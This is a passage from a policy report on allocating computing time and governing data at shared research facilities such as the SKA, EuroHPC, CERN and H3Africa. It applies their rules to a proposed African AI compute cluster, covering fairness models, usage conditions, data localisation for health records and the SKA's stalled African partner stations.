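| Shares, 5% open time | 3,994,560 | 1,997,280 | 665,760 | 70,080 at most, on average |
| Shares, one-third open time | 2,803,200 | 1,401,600 | 467,200 | 467,200 at most, on average |
| Equal split | 876,000 | 876,000 | 876,000 | 876,000 |

How much the choice matters depends on what people want to do. Fine-tuning a modest language model takes about three GPU-hours, so a non-contributor's 70,080 hours a year would cover more than 20,000 such jobs, probably more than a university new to the field could use. Training the same model from scratch takes about 33,000 GPU-hours, so a non-contributor could do it twice a year and the largest owner about 120 times. Five per cent is generous for teaching and adapting existing models, but very little for an institution that wants to build its own.

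The middle row of the table shows that if a third of all time is open and the five non-contributors win all of it, each gets as much time as the 10% owner. If the open share were any larger, the smallest owner would do better to leave and apply as an outsider. Owners would win some of the open time themselves, so the real limit is somewhat higher than a third, but with these contributions a quarter looks safe and a half looks too high.

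### Four kinds of fairness

The African Compute Initiative cannot simply copy the SKA's principle, because donors paid for its cluster and the universities that will use it did not. It needs another definition of fairness. Thwani reports that the UCT statistician Georgina Rakotonirainy listed four at the May workshop: proportional (an equal share of resources), temporal (equal waiting time), institutional (equal access across institutions) and social (room for underrepresented communities). "Proportional" here means equal shares, whereas the SKA's shares are in proportion to money.

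Rakotonirainy also warned that the four can conflict. Suppose the thousand-GPU cluster has 300 users, the number the ACI hopes to reach in its third year. An equal share for each user would be 23,360 GPU-hours, so a university with 100 users would get 2,336,000 and one with ten would get 233,600. Institutional fairness would instead give each university 876,000, so each researcher at the smaller one would get ten times as much as each researcher at the larger one. The organisers have to decide whether to divide time equally among people or among universities.

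Equal waiting time produces a third result. The obvious way to provide it is to run jobs in the order they arrive. If one university submits half of all the work, it will get about half the machine, or 3,504,000 GPU-hours, while everyone waits equally long. Universities with many experienced users submit more, so a plain queue favours them. Large jobs also tend to wait longer, because a job that needs 800 GPUs cannot start until 800 are free at once, whereas one that needs eight can use a small gap in the schedule. To make the waits equal, the operators would have to keep GPUs idle as they became free until the large job could start. Holding an average of 400 idle for twelve hours wastes 4,800 GPU-hours, enough to fine-tune about 1,600 models.

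A first-come queue works best for small requests. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) describes one for small companies and beginners. Staff take applications in the order they arrive, without ranking them. They check that the applicant is eligible and the project is technically sound, and can grant access within two working days. Each allocation is small and lasts at most three months, so nobody can hold much of the machine for long.

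Social fairness conflicts with institutional fairness, because treating institutions equally ignores why some of them have less. In the example, a rich university that chose not to contribute would receive the same 876,000 GPU-hours as a poor one that could not. South Africa's national Centre for High Performance Computing (CHPC) reports that the country's historically disadvantaged universities struggle to afford first-rate equipment, and that expertise is especially scarce in rural and poorer areas. Reserving 10% of the cluster, or 700,800 GPU-hours, for such universities would help them only if somebody also trained their staff to use it.

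South Africa's MeerKAT telescope, which has 64 dishes and will eventually become part of the SKA, uses a gentler adjustment. The South African Radio Astronomy Observatory's *MeerKAT 2026 Call for Proposals* (2026) offered at least 2,000 hours to project leaders from any country. When two applications are of similar merit, the observatory favors the one that supports the doctoral thesis of a student based in South Africa or builds South African capacity for the SKA's largest projects. Because this rule decides only near-ties, it sacrifices little scientific quality, but it also doesn't help a university whose applications never come close to succeeding.

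Merit review can favour teams that already have resources. A MeerKAT application with excellent science but a weak plan for processing the data is very unlikely to rank highly, and SARAO asks applicants to show that they have secured the computers they need. This requirement is reasonable, because data that nobody can process waste telescope time. But a team from a poorly equipped university may be rejected for lack of equipment even if its ideas are good, and some shared data-processing facilities accept only teams with a meaningful connection to South Africa. An AI cluster's operators can reduce this disadvantage by helping applicants with the technical plan before the judges see the application. They can also copy MeerKAT's use of pilot studies, in which a team has to complete a smaller project before asking for a large one, so that a newcomer could build a record on a few hundred GPU-hours.

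### EuroHPC's two stages

EuroHPC divides computing time first by financial contribution and then by merit. Under the European Union's 2021 regulation, the Union gets a share of each machine's time that matches its share of the cost. The host countries get the rest and agree among themselves how to divide it. Researchers then compete for the Union's share, with no national quotas. Public-sector users pay nothing, while companies doing commercial work pay market prices and can have at most 20% of the Union's time.

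EuroHPC also varies the review with the size and urgency of the request. The main routes, most of them listed in *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), are these:

| Route | Intended for | Time to a decision | Length of allocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playground | Small companies and beginners | 2 working days | 1 to 3 months |
| Development | Writing and improving code | 2 weeks after a monthly deadline | 6 or 12 months |
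| AI and data-intensive | Scientific AI projects | 1 month | 12 months |
| Regular | Large scientific computing | 4 months | 12 months |
| Extreme scale | The very largest projects | 6 months | 12 months |

A committee of leading scientists and engineers ranks applications to EuroHPC JU's Regular route on scientific and technical excellence. Academic, industrial and public-sector applicants use separate tracks, according to LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputing centre in Finland. The AI route is faster, with a shorter review and fixed allocations given to successful applicants on a first-come, first-served basis.

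An African cluster could adopt this arrangement almost unchanged. Four months of review is a long time in AI research, where a better base model may appear before the judges have met. That review is still necessary for a request of 500,000 GPU-hours, but it makes no sense for a student who needs three. The quick routes also let a new cluster do useful work in its first weeks, while its chips are worth most and before the owners have appointed a full review committee.

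EuroHPC's governing board regularly monitors how much of the Union's computing time goes to each country and type of user. If the results look uneven, the regulation suggests changing the time available to a type of user or offering training. A European country whose researchers win little time may therefore get help writing better applications, whereas an SKA Member that falls behind can ask for more telescope time. The European approach takes longer to work, but it addresses weak applications, which are the more likely cause of the imbalance.

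Outsiders have more difficulty getting time on European supercomputers than they will at the SKA. For the older machines, EuroHPC JU accepts researchers from only one African country, Tunisia. The board can admit users from any other country in justified cases, but it does not have to reserve time for them. An African researcher who wants to use a European supercomputer is therefore usually better off joining a European team, if the team's access route allows outside partners.

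Under the Council of the European Union's 2026 regulation, the Union and the participating states will receive time on EuroHPC's planned AI gigafactories in proportion to what they pay towards the computing equipment alone. On EuroHPC's mid-range supercomputers, running costs count too. The difference could be large for an African cluster whose donors like to buy equipment. Suppose equipment makes up 60% of a cluster's lifetime cost and electricity, staff and repairs make up the rest. A donor that buys a tenth of the equipment and pays for nothing else would get 10% of the time under the gigafactory rule, but 6% if all costs counted. Counting all costs seems fairer to whoever pays for the electricity.

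### Singapore and South Africa

A national facility has one main funder, so it can divide time by purpose. Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre revised its scheme in June 2026, after it acquired a new machine and demand for GPUs rose. Its *Strategic Resource Allocation Policy, Pricing* (2026) reserves 60% of the time on its A100 and H100 chips, and 70% on the newer H200s, for projects in the national research programme. Another 20% goes to universities and similar institutions for their own needs, and they help cover the costs. On the thousand-GPU cluster, a 60/20 split would give national priorities 4,204,800 GPU-hours and institutions 1,401,600.

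The separate percentages for each chip solve a problem the SKA has postponed. An H200 does more work in an hour than an A100, so a single total would let one group spend all its hours on the best chips while another got the same number of hours on the oldest. Any pool that mixes machines from several countries will need either separate totals or an agreed exchange rate between chips.

Dividing time by purpose is harder when several governments pay. Nigeria, Kenya, Senegal and Rwanda would have to agree which purposes come first, and each would then watch how many of the chosen projects were its own. Dividing the time by share and letting each country set priorities within its part would be easier.

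South Africa's national Centre for High Performance Computing (CHPC) already admits some users from other countries. The scientist in charge of a project, called the principal investigator, applies for hours for a registered research programme and manages the team's use of them. Only members of approved programmes get accounts. Users come from South Africa, the rest of southern Africa and the African countries that joined the SKA bid, according to PyCon ZA's *Centre for High Performance Computing*, a profile for a 2024 programming conference. The centre had 30 GPUs at the time. At 80% availability, they would supply 210,240 GPU-hours a year, which is less than the open time alone on the thousand-GPU cluster.

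### Should time follow money?

Tying time to payment gives institutions a reason to pay. Suppose the smallest owner of the thousand-GPU cluster withdrew its 10% and the cluster shrank to 900 GPUs. Under an equal split, its time would fall only from 876,000 to 788,400 GPU-hours, and it would save its entire contribution. Every owner could reason the same way, and the cluster might soon disappear. Under the SKA's rule, the withdrawing owner would lose all its 665,760 GPU-hours and have to compete for open time.

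Guaranteed shares also protect small contributors. If merit alone decided who got time, a country with a few young AI groups might pay 10% of the cost and get 3% of the machine time, because a large neighbour's experienced researchers write better applications. Its government would find that spending hard to defend at the next budget. A guaranteed share gives its researchers enough machine time to improve.

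The main objection to strict shares is that institutions with more money usually have more computing already. A laboratory with no GPUs gains a great deal from its first thousand GPU-hours because it can do work that was impossible before. The largest owner probably uses its four-millionth hour for a slightly more thorough version of work it could do anyway. If the aim is to get the most useful research out of a fixed number of chips, strict shares give too many hours to the largest owners. They would also reproduce inside Africa some of the inequality between Africa and richer regions that the shared clusters are meant to reduce.

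Shares can also leave chips idle, for example when a government pays for 10% of a cluster before its universities have enough trained people to use it. The SKA avoids much of this because scientists apply to a common competition, rather than each Member getting a block of hours, and staff adjust the result over several cycles. A cluster that does hand out blocks needs a rule that returns unused hours to everyone after, say, a month, because GPU-hours can't be stored. If the smallest owner used only half its time, this rule would release 332,880 GPU-hours and nearly double the open time.

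CERN's member states have funded it for seventy years without buying time on it, and this is the best evidence that states will pay for a facility on those terms. But thousands of physicists can use the same collisions, whereas a GPU that is training one group's model is unavailable to everyone else. Governments are likely to care more about who benefits from shared compute, because they can't use the hours that go to other countries.

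The case for shares therefore looks stronger for owners that have to raise the money, and weaker for the part of the cost that donors cover. A donor does not need GPU-hours, so if it pays for part of a cluster, the owners can treat it as a contributor and put its time into the open pool. Both the SKA and EuroHPC let their members give time away this way. If the 30% owner in the example were a development funder, its 1,997,280 GPU-hours would raise the open time to 2,347,680, or up to 469,536 for each of the five non-contributors, nearly seven times as much as before. The 60% and 10% owners would keep every hour they paid for, and the smaller of them would still get more time than an institution that paid nothing. However, the funder could later ask for its time back or attach conditions to it, so the owners should get the donation in writing for as long as the chips are likely to last.

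## What users may do with a shared facility and its results

A team that wins time on a shared machine accepts conditions of use, which limit what it may do with the machine and its output. The conditions determine who owns the output, who may see it and when, and which purposes are acceptable. Facilities often put these conditions in one document, but one condition can grant a team rights over a piece of work that another limits. A university might own a model and still have to publish it within a year. A hospital might let a team use patient records for malaria research and forbid every other use.

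### The SKA's data rules

The SKA Observatory will own the data its telescopes deliver to astronomers, according to Chrysostomou and colleagues. Its computers first correct the signals for instrument effects, and most teams will then need to process the results further before publishing. The Observatory does not claim to own what a team creates in that later work, but the team must make any processed data it publishes publicly available.

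Under *Tier 2 IP Policy* (Decker, 2021), institutions that contribute to the SKA keep the inventions and software they make for it, and give the Observatory a free and permanent licence to use them. The policy excludes telescope data from its definition of intellectual property. A university that writes an image-cleaning program for the SKA therefore owns the program, while the Observatory owns the data that go into it.

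Only the scientists named on a project and the Observatory's staff may open the project's data during a proprietary period, generally 12 months, after which the data go into a public archive. The council has yet to confirm the length. The period starts when the Observatory has assembled the data the team asked for and told the team they are ready, so a long series of observations does not use up the year. A team can give up its period early or ask for a longer one, but the Director-General will agree to an extension only in exceptional cases. The proprietary period rewards the people who thought of the observation, and the archive lets everyone else get more science out of the same telescope hours.

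During the proprietary period, the team may use the data only for the scientific goals in its approved application, which merit review assessed. Suppose a team wins time to map hydrogen in a distant galaxy and notices an unknown flashing star in the same images. The rules encourage the team to publish the discovery if this doesn't interfere with another team's goals, but it needs the Director-General's permission because the star was not in its application. The restriction exists mainly to protect other astronomers. Several projects can share the same observing time, so one team's unexpected discovery may be the result another team was promised. Once the data become public, anyone may study anything in them.

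A team that breaks the rules can lose the right to apply for telescope time, or its access to data, the SKA Observatory's software, or computing in the regional data centres. The Director-General decides, and the decision is final. These penalties are serious for radio astronomers because the SKA has no equivalent. They would matter less to an AI team that could rent the same chips elsewhere.

### Military work at CERN and the SKA

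CERN's founding treaty states that the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Both duties fall on the organisation. Visiting physicists are bound only by the director-general's authority and whatever general conditions the council approves for visitors. The treaty does not stop them from doing weapons research after they return home, or stop a weapons laboratory from reading CERN's papers. The duty to publish probably does as much as the military clause to discourage military involvement, since a government gains little advantage from research that its rivals can also read.

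The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, Russia, goes further than CERN, whose clause limits the work the organisation does, by also restricting how its results are used outside the laboratory. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) quotes the institute's declaration that results "can be used only for peaceful purposes". It is hard to see how the institute could enforce this against a stranger who reads a published paper.

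The SKA treaty, in the text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, has no clause on military or peaceful use. The Observatory's purpose under the treaty is to promote collaboration in radio astronomy, so an application to do military work would presumably fail because it isn't astronomy. A defence laboratory could still download the data after the proprietary period and use them as it liked.

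CERN's undated general principles for AI apply to "anyone using CERN computing facilities" and permit AI only for non-military purposes. They also require that its use be lawful, safe and under human control. The principles list no penalties and do not define a military purpose, but they are the closest existing text to what an African cluster could ask its users to accept when they first log in.

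The missing definition of "military" would matter a great deal on such a cluster. A speech recogniser for Hausa can help a clinic take notes or an army listen to radio traffic. If "military" covered everything an army might use, the rule would forbid most AI research. A narrower rule could cover work that a defence body commissions or pays for. Staff could check that by asking who funds a project, but they would miss a team that builds a targeting system with ordinary university money. It would be safer to forbid both defence-funded work and a short list of applications, such as designing or aiming weapons, whoever pays for them.

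Some African governments may not want a ban on military use. A state that pays for part of a cluster could reasonably expect its defence ministry to be allowed to use it, for example to find flaws in government networks before a hostile state does. The owners would have to settle this in the founding agreement, because a ministry that already has an account will resist losing it. A ban on military use would also not cover harmful civilian uses such as automated fraud, which are the more likely problem on a university machine.

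CERN's treaty also allows the director-general to accept gifts only if their conditions are consistent with the organisation's purposes. A donor-funded cluster with a similar rule could refuse, for example, a grant that required giving the donor exclusive rights to the models users train there.

### How H3Africa controls access to DNA data

The most developed African rules on the use of shared research data come from genetics. Between 2012 and 2022, the Human Heredity and Health in Africa programme (H3Africa) used money from the US National Institutes of Health and Britain's Wellcome foundation to pay for 51 projects led by African scientists. *Responsible governance of genomics data and biospecimens* (Rebai, Abayomi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programme collected 23,421 samples and released 23 datasets. The data describe people who agreed to particular uses, so the programme could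 not publish everything after a year the way the SKA intends to.

African researchers get a longer head start than SKA teams will. Under H3Africa's data policy (2020), a project's checked data stay in the consortium's own archive for nine months while the team that produced them analyses them. The data then move to the European Genome-phenome Archive (EGA), where approved outsiders can study them. Outsiders are expected not to publish or present their findings for another 12 months, unless the dataset has already appeared in a peer-reviewed paper. The producers can therefore have up to 21 months to publish first. This helps teams with few analysts and slow computers, though a well-equipped rival can prepare a paper during the embargo and publish it as soon as the embargo ends.

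An independent committee decides on requests for H3Africa's data and samples. Under its guidelines (H3Africa, 2020), the committee has nine voting members from outside the consortium, with expertise in genetics, ethics, law and other fields. Most should live in Africa. The funders help choose the members and can attend meetings, but cannot vote.

Rebai and colleagues report that the funders also required the projects to keep their data in the European archive because Africa lacked suitable infrastructure. The archive opens accounts for this data only when the committee tells it to. The DNA data of many Africans sit on servers in Europe, while a largely African committee decides who may read them. The committee relies on the archive's staff to carry out its decisions, so its control is contractual rather than physical.

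Applicants for H3Africa data must agree to use the data only for the approved research. They may not sell the data, pass them to anyone not named in the request or try to identify the people in them. The applicant's employer signs too, and the team reports every year. Physical samples run out, so the conditions for them are stricter. Researchers from outside the consortium can have samples only if they work with African scientists and help to build research capacity in Africa. They must make a new request before using leftover material for something else. A researcher who breaches the conditions loses access and can be refused it in future. If someone breaks the publication embargo, H3Africa may ask the journal to withdraw the paper.

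By the end of June 2023 the committee had received 28 requests for data, 13 of them from organisations in the United States and six from Africa. It had approved 16 and rejected one outright. The median wait for a first reply was 57 days. Applicants for data are encouraged but not required to work with an African scientist, but the committee asked about this in 61% of the cases it sent back. Rebai and colleagues suggest that African scientists made few requests partly because they lack computing capacity, although some may have got data informally from colleagues. If they are right about capacity, good access rules protected African data, but many African researchers still lacked the computing capacity to use the data.

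The programme's funding has ended, and H3Africa (2025) plans to have the committee serve genomic projects across Africa. If such a committee is funded, an AI cluster that handles health data could use it instead of setting up its own.

### The dispute over the Sanger Institute

In October 2019, *The Times* of London reported allegations that the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a large British genetics laboratory, had misused African DNA samples. Stellenbosch University in South Africa and other institutions had shared the samples under their own agreements. Whistleblowers alleged that the institute had planned to sell a chip based on those samples, called an array, that tests DNA for many known variants at once. They also alleged that it had discussed a deal with the company Thermo Fisher and had 75,000 arrays produced (Grens, *Sanger Institute Accused of Misusing African DNA Samples*).

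Some of the samples came from indigenous communities such as the Nama. TimesLIVE's *Stellenbosch University demands return of DNA samples* (2019) cites a report that donors had been told their DNA was for research on "population history and human evolution". Stellenbosch wrote to the institute in March 2019 to demand that it stop any commercial activity and return the samples and data.

The Sanger Institute denied the allegations. It said that a barrister had examined them in 2018 and found no wrongdoing, and that intellectual property lawyers had later found no breach of contract. It also said that one person working there had proposed a commercial product, which the institute had not pursued, and that it had sold nothing based on the research and received no revenue.

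Press reports from the same week differ on what Stellenbosch got back. TimesLIVE reported that the university had received neither samples nor data. In Research Professional News' *Stellenbosch in touch with communities involved in Sanger DNA study*, a university official said all the university's remaining samples had been returned, as far as it knew, and the data were on their way. The official also said the institute had confirmed in writing that the commercial activities had stopped.

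It is unclear from the public record whether anyone broke an agreement. The institute says it never pursued the proposed product, but Malherbe and Harriman, of Stellenbosch and the University of Sussex, say in a later presentation that it used the donors' tissue for commercial purposes. Moodley and Kleinsmidt argue in *Allegations of misuse of African DNA in the UK* that neither the donors nor the African researchers had consented to commercial use, and that consent forms should discuss it openly. Their recommendation seems right, because permission for "research" doesn't make clear whether a scientist may design something that a company could later sell. Agreeing on the limits beforehand is more important because a laboratory keeps what it has learned from samples even after returning them.

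H3Africa avoided much of this uncertainty with its own array, made by the American company Illumina. When H3Africa sequenced DNA specifically to design the array, it chose samples whose donors' consent did not rule out for-profit use. It gave Illumina the information needed to make the array's probes but no individual's data. Illumina may profit from manufacturing the arrays, but nobody from H3Africa who worked on them receives money from them.

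### Weights, training data and logs

AI work leaves behind a model's weights, which are the final values of its parameters, along with the training data and the logs. Logs record who ran which job, when and on how many GPUs, and often the job's progress and error messages. An African cluster could adapt the older facilities' rules like this:

| Output | Owner | Who may see it, and when | Permitted purposes |
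| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | The team's institutions, with a free research licence for the cluster's owners | The team for six months, then everyone, if the model passes a safety check | Those in the approved application until release, then those in the model's licence |
| Training data | Whoever supplied them | Only the people named on the project | Those the supplier and the people described in the data agreed to |
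| Logs | The facility | The team for its own jobs, and a few named staff | Counting hours, fixing faults, security and safety checks |

The SKA Observatory has a good claim to its data because it builds the telescopes and makes the observations. A compute facility contributes only the machine, while the team using it brings the data, the code and the idea. If the facility owned every model trained on its machine, it might also be held responsible for the harm those models did. It would be better off with a licence to the models, like the one the SKA Observatory gets for inventions, so that the universities that paid for the cluster can use what others train on it.

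The SKA's one-year privacy period is long for AI, where a newer base model can make a fine-tuned one obsolete within months. Automatic release is also riskier for models than for images of galaxies, which harm nobody. A team cannot recall weights once others have copied them, and anyone with a copy can cheaply retrain a modest model for a new purpose. A check before release would catch some dangerous models, but the grounds for withholding one should be narrow, because a team that hopes to sell its model has an incentive to call it too dangerous to share.

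Logs raise a problem of rivalry like the one behind the SKA's restrictions. At the African Compute Initiative, for example, they may show University of Cape Town staff what other universities are working on. Limiting who can read the logs protects unpublished ideas, but staff still need enough access to notice when a job looks wrong. How much they need depends on how they monitor workloads.

### A team that trains something else

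Suppose a team wins 40,000 GPU-hours to train a language model that covers several African languages. It abandons the project after 15,000 hours and uses the other 25,000 to build software for a bank that employs one of the team's members. The software predicts which borrowers will repay their loans. It may be legal, but the judges never considered it, and other applicants got less computing time because the judges approved the language model.

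This could hardly happen on the SKA telescopes, because the Observatory makes the observations itself, whereas users of a cluster write and submit their own programs. Under the SKA's rule, a team would ask permission before publishing results outside its approved goals, but by then it would have used the GPU-hours. H3Africa's rule for leftover samples suits compute better, because chip time, like DNA, gets used up. A team that finishes early or abandons its plan should return the remaining hours or make a new request for them.

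Researchers using a cluster should still be able to change their plans. The same team might find too little written Hausa to train on and switch to recorded speech for the same purpose, which should require only a short note to the staff. The team would need approval if it changed the model's purpose or intended users, used a new source of personal data, or took on a commercial sponsor. The loan model would need approval on at least two of these grounds.

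Users need quick answers to their requests. H3Africa's median wait of 57 days would take up nearly a sixth of a one-year allocation, which gives teams a reason not to ask. One staff member could decide simple cases within a few days and send difficult ones to a committee.

If the team goes ahead without asking, the facility can use the SKA's penalties almost unchanged by cutting off the team's access to shared data and software, cancelling its remaining hours and barring it from applying again. These penalties don't retrieve the loan model if the team has already copied it. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes in a common format, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The facility could keep weights on its own storage until the team has reported on the project, but this works only if its systems block large downloads. It could also ask websites that host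 models to remove a copy, much as H3Africa can ask a journal to withdraw a paper.

Requiring the university's signature may achieve more than any of these. H3Africa makes the applicant's employer a party to the agreement. A cluster could do the same, and cut a university's hours on the machine after repeated breaches. Cutting hours would be unfair to the university's other researchers if one person acted secretly, so the penalty should apply only where the university knew about the breaches or did nothing about them.

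### Health records that cannot leave the country

Suppose a Kenyan hospital wants to fine-tune a language model on 200,000 patient records, but its nearest large cluster is in Cape Town and a rule forbids it to send the records abroad. The African Union's Data Policy Framework is the natural place to look for a common approach. The framework, released in July 2022, guides member states on how to govern data (King'ori, Quee and Dorwart, *The African Union's Data Policy Framework*).

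The African Union's Data Policy Framework separates data sovereignty, broadly a country's authority over its data, from data localisation, a requirement to keep data inside the country. It advises against strict localisation, according to IAPP's *AU Data Policy Framework contains 'nuanced views' of data sovereignty, localization* (2023). Instead, according to Digital Policy Alert's *African Union adopted Data Policy Framework*, it recommends that personal data go only to countries that protect them adequately, and that governments make transfers easier with reciprocal agreements and standard contract clauses. H3Africa's arrangement with the European archive is a working example of sovereignty without localisation.

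The hospital cannot rely on the framework to override Kenyan law or the terms on which patients gave their data. ECDPM, a European think tank, finds that countries apply the African Union's data policies inconsistently and that some still require data to stay within their borders. The African Union has since drafted more detailed rules on categories of data and cross-border flows, and Panafrican News Agency's *AU begins talks on cross-border continental data sharing regulations* describes a workshop in Addis Ababa to complete them. Until governments adopt binding rules, the hospital has to find out what its own rule forbids. A contract with the cluster may be enough if the rule allows transfers with safeguards, but the records have to stay where they are if it forbids all transfers.

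Even then, the hospital can probably have its model. At 500 tokens each, the records come to 100 million tokens, and fine-tuning a model of 8 billion parameters on that much text takes about three GPU-hours. One local server with eight GPUs could finish in under half an hour. The shared cluster would train the base model on public text, which takes far more compute, and the hospital would download that model. Strict localisation is therefore a serious obstacle to training a large model from scratch on medical data, but only a modest one to adapting a language model.

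Whether the finished model may leave the country is harder to judge. Language models can memorise and repeat passages of their training text, so a copy sent to Cape Town might carry fragments of patients' records across the border. H3Africa could safely give Illumina a list of common DNA variants because the list described no individual, but the hospital can't be sure that the same is true of a model's weights. Removing names first helps, but Moodley and Kleinsmidt doubt that anyone can ever fully anonymise genetic samples, and a clinical note that mentions a rare disease and a small village may be just as easy to trace. The hospital should try to extract records from the model before sending it abroad, and keep the model in the country if it can extract any.

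Keeping the records in Kenya does not make every use of them acceptable, either. *Balancing protection of participants and other stakeholders with openness* describes the rules of MADIVA, an African health-data hub. Some of its genomic data come from people who gave broad consent, and researchers must go back to the original ethics committee before using the data in another project. A cluster could help by attaching such limits to the files. *Unleashing potential* reports that H3Africa already labels its datasets with standard codes for permitted uses. Scheduling software could refuse a job whose declared purpose didn't match the code, though it would not catch a team that declared a false purpose.

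A regional pool like the one Nigeria proposes would need to plan for data localisation from the start. The SKA's regional data centres cannot choose which data they store. That rule is sensible for images of the sky, but it would be unlawful for some medical records. The pool's software would have to track which country each file may be in and apply the same limit to backups. Logs would need the same limit, because an error message can contain part of the record that caused the error.

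## Hosting a facility and controlling it: the SKA in Africa

Even if a rule keeps medical records in Kenya, people elsewhere may still decide who can use them. Similarly, hosting a facility means having it on one's territory or campus, but the host may have little say over how it runs or whether it grows. The SKA is the main African test of how far hosting can be separated from control. Nine African countries offered to host the telescope together, but so far only South Africa has SKA dishes and a vote.

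### Nine countries, one bid

In the early 2000s, South Africans preparing the bid looked for large satellite dishes elsewhere in Africa that engineers could turn into radio telescopes. According to Chinigò and Nieber's *Imaginaries of outer space from Africa*, a delegation then visited the countries that had suitable dishes. South Africa ended up with eight partner countries: Botswana, Ghana, Kenya, Madagascar, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia and Zambia. Chinigò and Nieber argue that including them made the bid more convincing by presenting the telescope as African.

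The partners could also provide the distance astronomers needed between dishes. The smallest detail an array can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the distance between its farthest dishes. MeerKAT's dishes are spread over 8 kilometres. Engineering News (2026) puts the outermost African stations in the SKA design 3,000 kilometres from the core. At that distance, astronomers could see detail about 375 times finer than with MeerKAT at the same wavelength.

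The partner countries had a formal part in the bid. *African Square Kilometre Array (SKA) partner countries*, a 2010 statement by the South African Government, describes a working group of officials and technical experts and a steering committee of senior civil servants, both dating from April 2008. The African Union's heads of state endorsed the bid in July 2010.

The partners expected something fairly specific in return. *Africa steps up efforts for SKA bid* (SAnews, 2010) reported that if Africa won, the core would be near Carnarvon in the Northern Cape, with outlying stations of about 30 to 40 antennas in the partner countries. In May 2012 the SKA Organisation, the Observatory's predecessor, divided the project between South Africa and Australia. *Business congratulates SKA team* (SAnews, 2012) reported that about 70% of it would go to Africa, at a time when the plan was for some 3,000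 dishes. Two years later, *SKA focus turns to rest of Africa* (Wild, 2014) reported that the eight partners "will also have dishes".

These assurances came from South African officials and the local press. South Africa's government could not commit other countries' money, and the Observatory that now decides what to build did not exist until 2021.

In June 2026, South Africa was still the only African country among the Observatory's 14 Members. SKAO also listed two observers, a Japanese institute and a South Korean one. A country can be an observer while it discusses membership, but none of the eight partners was one, so none appeared close to joining. The partners also do not contribute directly to the budget. They helped steer the bid, but as non-Members they have no formal say in whether the Observatory ever builds their stations.

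### A second phase with no date

The planners divided construction into two phases and put the partner countries' stations in the second. *Science, astronomy, and sacrifice zones* (Chinigò and Walker, 2020) gave the second phase's projected start as the late 2020s, but it now has no start date. The first phase ran short of money, and the second has had to wait, apparently without any single decision to postpone it.

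In 2016 the project's board capped the cost of the first phase at €674 million. New Zealand announced in July 2019 that it was pulling out because of delays and rising costs. That November, Physics World's *Square Kilometre Array hit by €250m shortfall* (2019) reported that the project's scientists hoped to raise more than €100 million of the shortfall within a year, to avoid cutting into the core research.

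Some of the money was still missing five years later. Slides by Simon Berry, from about August 2024, show the Observatory building 144 dishes in South Africa first, with construction formally ending in March 2029. The date for the full 197 is "TBD", though SKAO describes the 197 as its "firm intention". The partner countries are therefore waiting for 53 South African dishes that have no date, and their own stations look unlikely before the 2030s.

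South Africa's Department of Science and Innovation wrote in April 2024 that a later expansion into the partner countries "is envisioned". But the later phase has no date, and it was to include most of the telescope. The full first phase has only about 7% of the 3,000 dishes expected in 2012. South Africa has its own reason to want the expansion, since the treaty credits a host's existing equipment only towards a later phase. However, South Africa has one vote among 14, so it cannot by itself deliver what its ministers promised.

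### The African VLBI Network

The partner countries were supposed to get telescopes sooner through a separate project, the African VLBI Network. In very long baseline interferometry (VLBI), telescopes hundreds or thousands of kilometres apart observe the same object and time their recordings with very precise clocks, so that a computer can combine them later. Africa has about three dozen large satellite dishes from the 1970s and 1980s, and engineers in Australia, Ireland and Japan had already turned similar ones into telescopes. South Africa's foreign ministry paid for the network through its African Renaissance Fund, according to SAnews' *SA, SKA partners developing a new African network of telescopes* (2014). The aim was to prepare the partners for the SKA by training scientists and engineers.

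Bempong-Manful, Wongphechauxsorn and colleagues, in *Extending the SKA Across Africa*, review the results after nearly two decades:

| Country | Telescope | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Africa | 26-metre dish at Hartebeesthoek | Operating |
| Ghana | Converted 32-metre satellite dish near Accra | Operating |
| Kenya | 32-metre satellite dish at Longonot | Conversion not started; site badly deteriorated |
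| Zambia | 32-metre satellite dish near Lusaka | Conversion not started; new site set aside elsewhere |
| Madagascar | 32-metre satellite dish | Conversion not started |
| Mauritius | 11-metre dish | Not started |
| Mozambique | 7.6-metre dish | Not started |
| Botswana | New 15-metre dish | Construction planned for 2026 |
| Namibia | New 15-metre dish | Planned |

The South African dish dates from 1961, when NASA used it to communicate with space probes, so the network has added one working telescope, in Ghana. That dish carried satellite traffic from 1979 until 2009. Engineers treated its corrosion, realigned the structure and replaced the control electronics, and in 2017 it made a successful test observation with European telescopes. South Africa's dish is still the only one on the continent that takes part in regular VLBI sessions.

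Bempong-Manful and colleagues blame the delays on cost, a shortage of specialists, limited local manufacturing and slow bureaucracies. In Kenya, years of disuse had damaged the station, and nearby settlements had grown, causing radio interference. Kenya has turned to a low-cost training telescope at a university in Nairobi. Gaps in the network also make the working dishes less useful, because a network needs about four telescopes to make images of complicated objects.

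Madagascar had to wait for others to decide the future of its telescope. South African delegations judged the dish at Arivonimamo, an hour from the capital, suitable and advised Malagasy professors to start teaching astrophysics. The University of Antananarivo opened a master's programme in 2014, and in 2017 the science ministry agreed a 20-year lease with the company that owned the dish. The SKA project then withdrew its support, because converting Ghana's dish had cost more than expected and produced less science than a new dish would have. The withdrawal was probably sensible engineering, but it came after Madagascar had committed to the degree and the lease. The SKA now plans a new telescope on a better site in Madagascar, but nobody has built it. In March 2022 a student told Nieber that he had heard about the country's part in the SKA at least three years earlier and knew nothing of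 its progress.

Botswana and Namibia have stopped relying on the SKA's second phase. The Botswana International University of Science and Technology will host a dish of the same type as the SKA's, but it is funded separately and is not one of the Observatory's 197 dishes. In Namibia, a group of European and African universities plans to build a telescope for imaging black holes, with support from the European Research Council.

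The network did better at training people than at building telescopes. Programmes connected with it have taught hundreds of students and professionals in radio astronomy, engineering and data science. Bempong-Manful and colleagues now propose building a few new SKA-type dishes across the continent, from Morocco to Mauritius, instead of more conversions. New dishes of a single design would be easier to maintain, but they would still need funding.

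### Land and radio silence in the Karoo

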